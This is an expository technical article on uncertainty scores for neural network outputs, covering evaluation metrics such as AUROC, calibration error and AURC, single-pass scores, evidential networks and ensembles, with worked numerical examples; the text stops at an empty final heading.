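# Scalar uncertainty measures from neural network outputs: methods, cost and thresholds

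## What an uncertainty score is and how its quality is measured

An uncertainty score is a single number computed for one output of a neural network, and it is higher when the output deserves less trust. Usually, a system acts on outputs with low scores and withholds the others, so that a self-driving car can pull over or a doctor can read a scan that the software could not classify reliably. Many authors use confidence instead, which is the same information with the sign reversed. Engineers have studied classifiers that may decline to answer since C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s, but the literature on neural networks is more recent. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) covers 76 papers on networks with such a "reject option", most of which add the rejection step after training.

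### From many outputs to one number

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts the class with the largest value. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this value as the network's confidence. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, which is 0.34 here.

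Accepting or rejecting is a yes-or-no act, so a rule for it has to sort all possible outputs into two groups. A list of probabilities has no natural order from better to worse. Take the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). By the largest probability, the second deserves more trust. By entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread, the first does. An aggregator, meaning a formula that turns the many values into one score, settles the matter by fixing an order, and different aggregators fix different orders. Once there is a score u(x) for the input x, the rule is short. Xia and Bouganis, in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, write it as:

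reject if u(x) > t, otherwise accept

where t is the threshold.

An output can be untrustworthy for two reasons, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) illustrates with handwritten digits. One image shows a digit that could be a 1 or a 4. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image itself, so more training data would not remove it. Another image clearly shows a four in Roman numerals, but a network trained only on Arabic digits was not trained on that form. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more varied training data would reduce. One minus the top probability should be high in both cases, but the softmax does not guarantee this for the Roman numeral.

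Weiss and Tonella require only that a score increase strictly with the likelihood of an error. A score can rank every output correctly even if its values are meaningless as probabilities, so researchers use several tests of quality, and the same score can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Ten predictions, three tests

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, seven correct and three wrong. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence. The last column lists the square of each confidence for later use.

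| Prediction | Confidence | Uncertainty score | Outcome | Confidence squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | correct | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | correct | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | correct | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | correct | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | correct | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | correct | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | correct | 0.20 |
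| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.12 |

**Ranking.** The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one:

AUROC = P( u(wrong) > u(correct) )

An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than every correct one, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. Of the wrong predictions, prediction 10 has a higher score than all seven correct ones, prediction 8 has a higher score than six of them, and prediction 4 has a higher score than three. That makes 16 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

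Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this AUROC does not take the classifier's accuracy into account. Comparing the AUROCs of two systems that give different answers can also mislead, because the systems make different mistakes. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, liken this to comparing two systems on two different datasets. The system with the higher AUROC may only have made errors that were easier to detect.

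**Calibration.** This test asks whether the numbers are true as probabilities. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should turn out correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as:

P( correct | confidence = p ) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

No finite dataset holds enough predictions at each exact value of p, so the usual estimate groups them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in the bin:

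ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

We can split the ten predictions into two bins at 0.5. The eight above 0.5 have an average confidence of 0.775 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.025. The two below have an average confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04. With so few predictions, the ECE depends a good deal on the choice of bins. A single bin would give an ECE of zero, since average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, and five equal bins would give 0.08.

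A more accurate network can be worse calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network of an old design had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, while a more accurate 110-layer network was badly overconfident. During one stretch of training, the deeper network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Given the age of the study, these results are useful here mainly to show that accuracy and calibration are separate properties.

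The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome a, where a is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ_i (c_i − a_i)²

The Brier score for the ten predictions is 0.174, and lower is better. Another version uses the whole list of class probabilities. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration. Traub and colleagues consider this a drawback when testing rejection, because a change in calibration can change the score without changing any accept-or-reject decision.

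**Selective prediction.** The third test looks at what happens when a system uses the score. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers at threshold t, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage(t) = (number accepted) / n

selective risk(t) = (number accepted and wrong) / (number accepted)

At t = 0.35 the system accepts predictions 1 to 7, so coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is 1/7, about 14%, compared with 30% with no rejection. At the stricter t = 0.25 it accepts five predictions, one of which is wrong, so selective risk rises to 20%. A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate, because the system can reject correct predictions, here two of them, while still accepting a confident wrong one.

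Risk and coverage need to be read together, since a system can nearly always look more accurate by answering less. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, show one for a CIFAR-100 classifier scored by its largest softmax value. The risk is about 0.29 when the classifier answers everything and about 0.06 when it answers only the more confident half. A score that ranked every error as more uncertain than every correct answer would bring the risk to zero at any coverage up to 0.71.

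Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a summary. In practice it is the average selective risk as the system accepts the one most confident prediction, then the two most confident, and so on to all n:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ_k (selective risk with the k most confident accepted)

The AURC for the ten predictions is 0.153. The best possible order would give 0.065, and the difference, 0.088, is the excess AURC. Users who already know their operating point can instead read a single value from the curve, such as coverage at 5% risk (30% here) or risk at 80% coverage (25% here).

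### Squaring the confidence

Squaring every confidence lowers all the values but keeps the predictions in the same order.

| Measure | Original | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Average confidence (accuracy is 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| Coverage at t = 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Selective risk at t = 0.35 | 0.14 | 0 |

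The ranking measures do not change, but the calibration error more than quadruples. The last two rows matter most to operators. If an operator keeps the threshold at 0.35, the system answers three inputs in ten, down from seven. Moving the threshold to 0.58 completely restores the original behaviour, but the operator needs labelled examples to find that value.

Engineers often repair calibration after training with temperature scaling, which rescales all logits by one parameter fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Estienne and colleagues applied a slightly more general correction to VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.044, but the AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092. Whether the correction improved the system depends on the purpose of evaluation,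 which researchers disagree about.

### Averaging over thresholds or fixing a cost

The case for fixing a cost starts from the user. A wrong answer does some harm, an abstention does some other harm (a person has to look at the case, say), and a good system keeps the total low. Set the cost of a wrong answer to 1 and the cost of an abstention to γ. Estienne and colleagues write the average cost per input as:

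cost = selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage)

Many common scores already have this form, with an implicit γ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, observe that plain accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer (γ = 1), the rate of wrong answers over all questions counts it as a correct one (γ = 0), and accuracy minus that rate puts it midway (γ = 0.5). In their example, a cautious language model attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder model attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model has a wrong-answer rate of 0.05% and an accuracy of 4.95%, compared with 8% and 72% for the bolder model. By the cost formula, the cautious model is better only if an abstention costs less than about 0.11 of a wrong answer.

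When an evaluation leaves the penalty for abstaining implicit, that penalty is often badly chosen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. It proposes stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer then earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. In the notation above, this sets the abstention penalty γ to 1 − t. The opposite mistake is to set no penalty for abstaining. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), on the detection of power-line defects, warns that a model can then lower its apparent risk without limit by refusing to answer.

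Any fixed penalty reflects the needs of only one user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty yields a single operating point. Traub and colleagues argue that a result at one threshold can also mislead developers who want to know which method is better in general, rather than for a particular application. They therefore want a measure that covers all thresholds, but they think AURC is a poor one because a few confident errors dominate it.

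The ten predictions show the effect. Exchange the outcomes of predictions 1 and 4, so that the most confident prediction is now the wrong one. The AURC more than doubles, from 0.153 to 0.337. Traub and colleagues propose to divide the number of accepted errors by all inputs, where selective risk divides by the accepted ones only. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, has a closed form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

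where acc is the accuracy. The same exchange takes it from 0.095 to 0.125. The choice matters outside toy examples. Across 13 scoring methods, the top three changed on 5 of 6 datasets when Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC. In one case on CIFAR-10, another image set, AURC was better for a method with both lower accuracy and worse ranking than its rival, because of a handful of confident errors on images that turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

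Any area metric also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested estimators of whether a security filter for AI systems had judged correctly. One estimator's AURC was 18–35% lower than that of an unranked baseline, but at a tolerated risk of 10% it kept only 14.4% of one filter's decisions and under 2% of the decisions of two others. Xia and Bouganis built a system that spends extra computation only on inputs whose scores lie near the chosen threshold. They consider AURC unsuitable for it because the system improves results only near that threshold.

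Estienne and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AURC and AUGRC do not register poor calibration, as the squared confidences show. Suppose rejecting an input has a cost of γ = 0.35. If the score is a true probability of error, rejecting whenever u(x) > γ (Chow's rule) gives the lowest expected cost. With the original scores, this policy costs 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.205 per input, and no other threshold does better on these ten predictions. With the squared confidences, it costs 0.245, yet AURC and AUGRC are unchanged. Their measure, ECUAS, registers poor calibration without requiring a single value of γ, because it averages the cost of this policy over all values, with weights set by a parameter n. On the VGG19 classifier, where AURC had slightly worsened, the normalised ECUAS with n = 0 improved from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a naive system that ignores its input.

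When the parameter n is 1 and the number of possible answers is very large, ECUAS reduces to the error rate plus the Brier score. Consistent with this, the published figures for one language model on trivia questions are an error rate of 0.251, a Brier score of 0.132 and an ECUAS of 0.382. Traub and colleagues consider the heavy weight that AURC gives to confident errors a defect, whereas Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0, the setting that penalises such errors most, for high-stakes uses. Neither position is a mathematical truth. The heavy penalty seems right if a confident error in the test set is a missed tumour, but Traub and colleagues' position is stronger if the error is probably a labelling mistake.

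Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in who sets the threshold and how. Estienne and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit users who tune the threshold empirically and do not need interpretable scores. For these users the ranking matters most, and selective risk near the intended coverage is the most direct evidence of its quality. Users who derive the threshold from costs, or who show the score to a doctor as a probability, also need calibration, and a good AUROC or AURC is not evidence that a score is calibrated.

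## Scores computed from a single classifier output

The uncertainty scores that require the least computation use one trained network and one forward pass per input. A classifier computes a vector of internal features from the image or text, turns the features into one logit per class, and turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers have built scores from the features, the logits and the probabilities, and from extra outputs that they train the network to produce.

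### Class probabilities

Write p₁ for the largest class probability and p₂ for the second largest. Three formulas are in common use:

maximum softmax probability: u = 1 − p₁

margin: u = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

entropy: u = −Σ_k p_k × log₂ p_k

Entropy is in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all K classes are equal. With two classes the three formulas always put inputs in the same order, because the larger probability fixes the smaller one. With more classes they can disagree. Take three outputs of a classifier with 31 classes:

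| Output | Largest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| q: 0.7, and thirty classes at 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 2.35 |
| r: 0.5, and five classes at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.16 |

q is the most certain output by maximum probability but the least certain by entropy. The maximum does not depend on how the remaining 0.3 is spread over the other classes, whereas those thirty small probabilities contribute 1.99 of q's 2.35 bits of entropy. The margin also ranks q as most certain but, unlike the maximum, ranks r as more certain than p.

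If the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally bad, the chance of an error is 1 − p₁, which is 0.4 for p and 0.3 for q. The maximum therefore ranks the two correctly for deciding whether to accept the predicted class, while entropy reverses the order. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty about the class, which may matter more to a doctor following up a rejected case, since p leaves two diagnoses to tell apart and q leaves thirty-one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on selective prediction in reasoning models, ranks answers by the maximum and uses the margin, on a log scale, only to break ties.

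### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, T = 2 lowers the top probability from 0.66 to 0.50. Engineers choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on n labelled examples held back from training:

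NLL(T) = −(1/n) × Σ_i log p_{y_i}(T)

where y_i is the correct class of example i. An example adds a large amount when its correct class had a low probability, so an overconfident network ends up with a T above 1. With one number to fit, the search can be crude. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* tries 311 values between 0.1 and 50 on a few hundred questions.

The predicted class never changes, because division by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest. The ranking of different inputs can change, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives when. Let g_j be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class j. Then:

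p₁(T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j / T))

With two classes, the sum has one term, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every T. With three or more, the terms respond to T at different rates, so the order can change. In the paper's example, one input has logits (−2, −3, −3), with gaps of 1 and 1, and another has logits (0, −0.1, −3), with gaps of 0.1 and 3. The first input has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but the lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). This happens because raising T considerably increases both of the first input's terms, while the second input's larger term was already near its maximum and increases little.

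The paper seems to understate how many inputs scaling can affect. It concludes that scaling can improve selective prediction only for a "vanishingly small subset of inputs", those whose logits satisfy an exact equality. But the equality marks the temperature at which two inputs swap ranks, and any pair that reaches this point between T = 1 and the fitted T ends up in reverse order. In Estienne and colleagues' test on VGG19, a similar correction slightly worsened the AURC. Because scaling can change the AURC, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports it both before and after scaling.

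Sensitivity to the temperature T makes comparisons between scores less reliable. As T approaches zero, the ranking by maximum probability approaches the ranking by the gap between the two largest logits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that no scale between the extremes is canonical, so a researcher could make a softmax-based score look better or worse by rescaling the logits, without changing accuracy. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) picks the T with the best AURC on held-out data, though this T need not give calibrated probabilities. Rankings by the largest logit or by the gap between the two largest avoid the problem because they don't depend on T.

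Other calibration methods can damage the ranking more. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with one of perhaps ten values, which creates many ties. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered the AUROC.

### The energy score

The softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to each of the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 gives exactly the same probabilities, so every score above stays the same too. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, keeps the overall level:

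u = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy score is −2.42 for the original logits and −7.42 after adding 5 to each, so an input with larger logits counts as more familiar. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not directly fix the logits' overall level. Any link between that level and unfamiliar inputs is therefore empirical, and users have to test for it in each network. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score detected images from other datasets about as well as softmax entropy.

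### Distance and density in feature space

A network's features are the numbers it computes just before the logits. Training examples of one class tend to lie close together in this space, so an input that lies far from every class is probably unlike the training data. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the feature vector h to the nearest class mean μ_c:

u = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

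Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, shared by all classes, and its inverse adjusts for how widely each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 4 in the second. The original method of Lee and colleagues (2018) also perturbs the input, combines scores from several layers and needs out-of-distribution examples for tuning, which many users do not have.

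Mukhoti and colleagues do without these additions. Their method, DDU, fits a separate Gaussian to each class in one pass through the training set and adds up the densities, weighted by class frequency:

q(h) = Σ_c q(h | c) × q(c), with u = −log q(h)

The method fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances. Together these keep distances between features roughly proportional to distances between inputs.

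The test used handwritten digits, many of them deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the foreign inputs. Softmax entropy was high for ambiguous digits and low for clear ones, but it was arbitrary for clothing. Different networks trained on the same data could give the same picture a low, middling or high entropy. Feature density separated clothing from digits in a network with the two safeguards, while in two older designs without them the densities overlapped. It did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. Training on more of the digits raised the density and left the entropy about the same. Since only epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, this is fairly direct evidence that the two scores measure different things.

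DDU therefore uses both the density and the softmax entropy. If the density is low, the softmax output should not be trusted. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer because they prove that one Gaussian mixture cannot in general give both the best density estimate and the best class probabilities. Engineers can apply temperature scaling to that layer without changing the density. It is less clear how well the method works on larger problems. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found DDU the weakest of 18 methods at telling corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones.

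### Added and altered outputs

Engineers can train an additional output to predict the score instead of computing it from the network's existing outputs. A loss prediction head is a small network that takes the features and estimates the loss of the main prediction. A correctness prediction head estimates the probability that the predicted class is right, and is trained with a target of 1 for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones. Training either head requires examples of errors, but an accurate network may make few on its own training data.

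SelectiveNet, one of the designs in Hasan and colleagues' survey, trains the accept-or-reject decision together with the classifier. A selection head outputs a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and training minimises:

selective risk + λ × max(0, C − coverage)²

Risk and coverage here weight each example by g(x). Without the second term, the network could lower its risk by accepting almost no examples. The target coverage C must be set before training, although a later variant learns it. A third output classifies every example regardless of g(x). Without it, training would focus on the accepted examples before the network had learned basic features, and the network would overfit them. Other designs add a "reject" class to the classifier and abstain whenever that class has the highest score.

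Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, change the form of the output itself. Their network predicts a length R and a direction d, and multiplies them to get its answer. The correct direction always has length 1, but training does not force the predicted one to. The score is the deviation:

u = R × | ‖d‖ − 1 |

If a network gives two classes equal weight and outputs R = 1 and d = (0.5, 0.5), the length of d is 0.71 and the score u is 0.29. Choi and colleagues prove that the prediction error is at least u × (1 − ε), where ε is small if the error in R is small compared with the error in direction. When ε is small, a high score therefore guarantees a large error, but a low score does not guarantee a small one. For example, a network that outputs (1, 0) when the answer is (0, 1) has a score of zero.

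### Evidential networks

A probability of 0.45 can come from a lot of conflicting evidence or from hardly any evidence. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to tell these cases apart by having the network output a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities, with one positive parameter α_k per class:

density(p) ∝ Π_k p_k^(α_k − 1)

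If every α_k is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Larger parameters concentrate the density around its mean, which is α_k / S for class k, where S is the sum of all the parameters. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, and the method sets α_k = e_k + 1. The class probabilities are the mean, and the uncertainty score is:

u = K / S

This score is also called vacuity, and some authors write it as C/S, where C is the number of classes. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. The first row below is an example from *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

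| Parameters α | Mean probabilities | 1 − p₁ | K/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.2, 1.2) | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| (20, 12, 12) | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same class probabilities, and only K/S distinguishes them. In the last row, K/S is low because there is plenty of evidence, but the predicted class is a guess among three, so a system that rejected predictions on K/S alone would accept this one. *probly* (2026) therefore uses K/S only for epistemic uncertainty and takes the entropy of the mean as the total uncertainty.

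Implementations also differ in how they turn logits into evidence. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets negative logits to zero and keeps the rest, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses the smooth function log(1 + exp(z)), and *probly* uses exp(z). For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, these give K/S values of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.21. Networks trained with different functions would learn different logits, so the differences in practice would probably not match these exactly, but K/S clearly depends on the choice of function. With exp(z), S equals K + Σ_k exp(z_k), and K/S ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does, so any difference in ranking between the two methods comes from how the networks were trained.

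A common training loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution:

loss = Σ_k (y_k − m_k)² + Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)

where m_k is the mean for class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training adds a penalty with weight λ, which pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

### The objection to evidential training

The second term of that loss shrinks as S grows. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows the consequence for a coin. If the coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the average loss with the mean at 0.7 is 0.42 + 0.42/(S + 1), which is lowest when S is infinite and K/S is zero. The formula is the same after 700 heads in 1000 tosses, so minimising the loss implies complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7, however few tosses there were.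 A Bayesian who starts with all probabilities equally likely would have S = 12 after ten tosses and S = 1002 after a thousand, so K/S would fall from 0.17 to 0.002.

A penalty for departing from the uniform Dirichlet prevents the collapse, but the penalty's weight, λ, then determines the result. With log loss in place of squared error and a Kullback–Leibler penalty (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the minimiser for the coin has S = 2 + 1/λ. Setting λ = 0.1 gives S = 12, which matches the Bayesian value after ten tosses but is far too low after a thousand. The usual evidential penalty acts only on the wrong classes, so this formula does not carry over exactly, but the dependence on λ is still a concern. *probly* sets λ to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

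Could a better loss solve the problem? Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that none will. For ordinary probabilities there are losses, such as squared error, that a forecaster minimises on average only by reporting their true belief. Now let the belief be a distribution Q over lists of probabilities, and let L(R, k) be the loss for reporting R when class k occurs. By the forecaster's own lights:

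expected loss of reporting R = Σ_k (mean probability of class k under Q) × L(R, k)

The expected loss depends on Q only through its mean. The Dirichlet distributions (2, 1.2, 1.2) and (20, 12, 12) have the same mean, so any given report has the same expected loss whichever of the two the forecaster believes. Therefore, no loss can make the honest report uniquely optimal in both cases.

The theorem in the paper covers two families of losses. In one, the loss is always lower for the report that gives the observed class a higher mean probability. In the other, a pull towards flat distributions can outweigh this. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that some losses belong to neither family. The first half of the theorem, as worded in January 2023, also looks slightly too strong. With two classes, squared error computed at the mean belongs to the first family, and an honest report minimises it. Any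 other report with the same mean also minimises it, so the main conclusion survives. Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data. Learning Q from examples would require a sample of different true probabilities for the same input, but labels are single classes and each input has only one true set of probabilities. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which then affects the resulting amount of uncertainty.

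Few of the replies dispute the mathematics. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts that the loss minimiser puts all its weight on a single point, and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It adds a term that favours spread-out distributions, and it stops training before the distribution collapses to a point. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended effect of the prior and the penalty. This describes the method fairly, but it means the designer determines the size of the uncertainty. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) concedes more and replaces the training objective with one derived from possibility theory, a separate formalism for incomplete knowledge.

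Another argument for these scores is that they work in practice. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which evidential networks detected out-of-distribution inputs well, even though their uncertainty has no Bayesian meaning. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential networks ranked their own errors better than the other methods did, but they took the best of fourteen aggregators for each method, so the result does not test K/S specifically. In their own experiment, Hayta and colleagues dropped the averaging over the Dirichlet distribution and computed the loss at its mean, which includes an ordinary softmax classifier as a special case. On a set of spoken commands, this did about as well at selective prediction as the original method. The simpler loss depends only on the class probabilities,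 so explicitly training the Dirichlet's spread contributed little to the good results there.

The heuristic defence seems sufficient for ranking outputs, but it does not justify reading K/S = 0.2 as a measured amount of ignorance, or keeping a threshold after retraining with a different λ. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes evidential learning as unsuitable for proper epistemic uncertainty. It also notes that there are few principled ways to check such estimates, and proposes a test of "epistemic calibration" for any method that outputs a distribution over probabilities.

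## Scores computed from several predictions

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities in one pass. Most other methods approximate such a distribution by making several predictions for the same input. They treat differences between these predictions as a sign of what the model has not learned.

### How to obtain several predictions

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture, trained separately. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the training data in a different order. Many sets of weights fit the training data well, so the networks end up with different weights and disagree on some inputs. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' class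 probabilities.

All five networks train on the full dataset. Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on its own random sample of N examples, drawn with replacement from a dataset of N. The sample misses a given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37 for large N, so each model trains on about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

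Monte Carlo dropout produces several predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's activations at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network repeatedly, which gives a slightly different prediction each time.

Other methods sample the weights. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior p(w | D) is the probability of the weights w given the training data D, and the ideal prediction averages over it:

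p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) × p(w | D) dw

This integral can't be computed exactly for a large network, so the Laplace approximation and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) replace the posterior with a Gaussian and draw a few sets of weights from it. The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss. SWAG saves the weights at several points during training and fits the Gaussian to those.

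A shallow ensemble, one of the methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, has one shared network with several output heads. This saves computation, but all heads receive the same features from the shared network, so feature collapse there would degrade all their predictions.

*Can we trust our models?* notes that some ensemble techniques can be read as approximate sampling from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this reading of dropout, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and engineers often fix the dropout rate without using that data. They found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

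### Turning the predictions into one score

Write p_mk for the probability of class k in prediction m, p̄_k for the average over all M predictions, and H for entropy in bits. The common aggregators are:

entropy of the mean: u = H(p̄)

mean entropy: u = (1/M) × Σ_m H(p_m)

mutual information: u = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ_m H(p_m)

one minus the maximum of the mean: u = 1 − max_k p̄_k

variance of probabilities: u = (1/M) × Σ_m Σ_k (p_mk − p̄_k)²

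Here are their values for three pairs of predictions with two classes:

| Two predictions | Entropy of mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information | 1 − max of mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

The first two pairs have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the entropy and the maximum of the mean are the same for both. This may not matter if the only decision is whether to accept or reject a prediction, because if the average is correct, either class has an even chance of being wrong in both cases.

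The cause of the uncertainty affects what to do after a rejection. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give the example of a photograph that a network cannot classify. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, a person may recognise it. If something is blocking the view, a person will do no better, and another picture is needed.

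Engineers can also compute the variance from the logits. The raw variance has a flaw, because adding the same constant to all of one network's logits changes the variance but leaves its probabilities untouched. A more elaborate version, which de Jong and colleagues call Gaussian logits, borrows from regression. There, each network m outputs a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m², and the variance of the combined prediction is:

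total variance = (1/M) × Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) × Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. For classification, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit. The method then draws random logits using either the noise or the disagreement as their variance, applies the softmax, averages the probabilities and takes the entropy.

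### Splitting the total entropy

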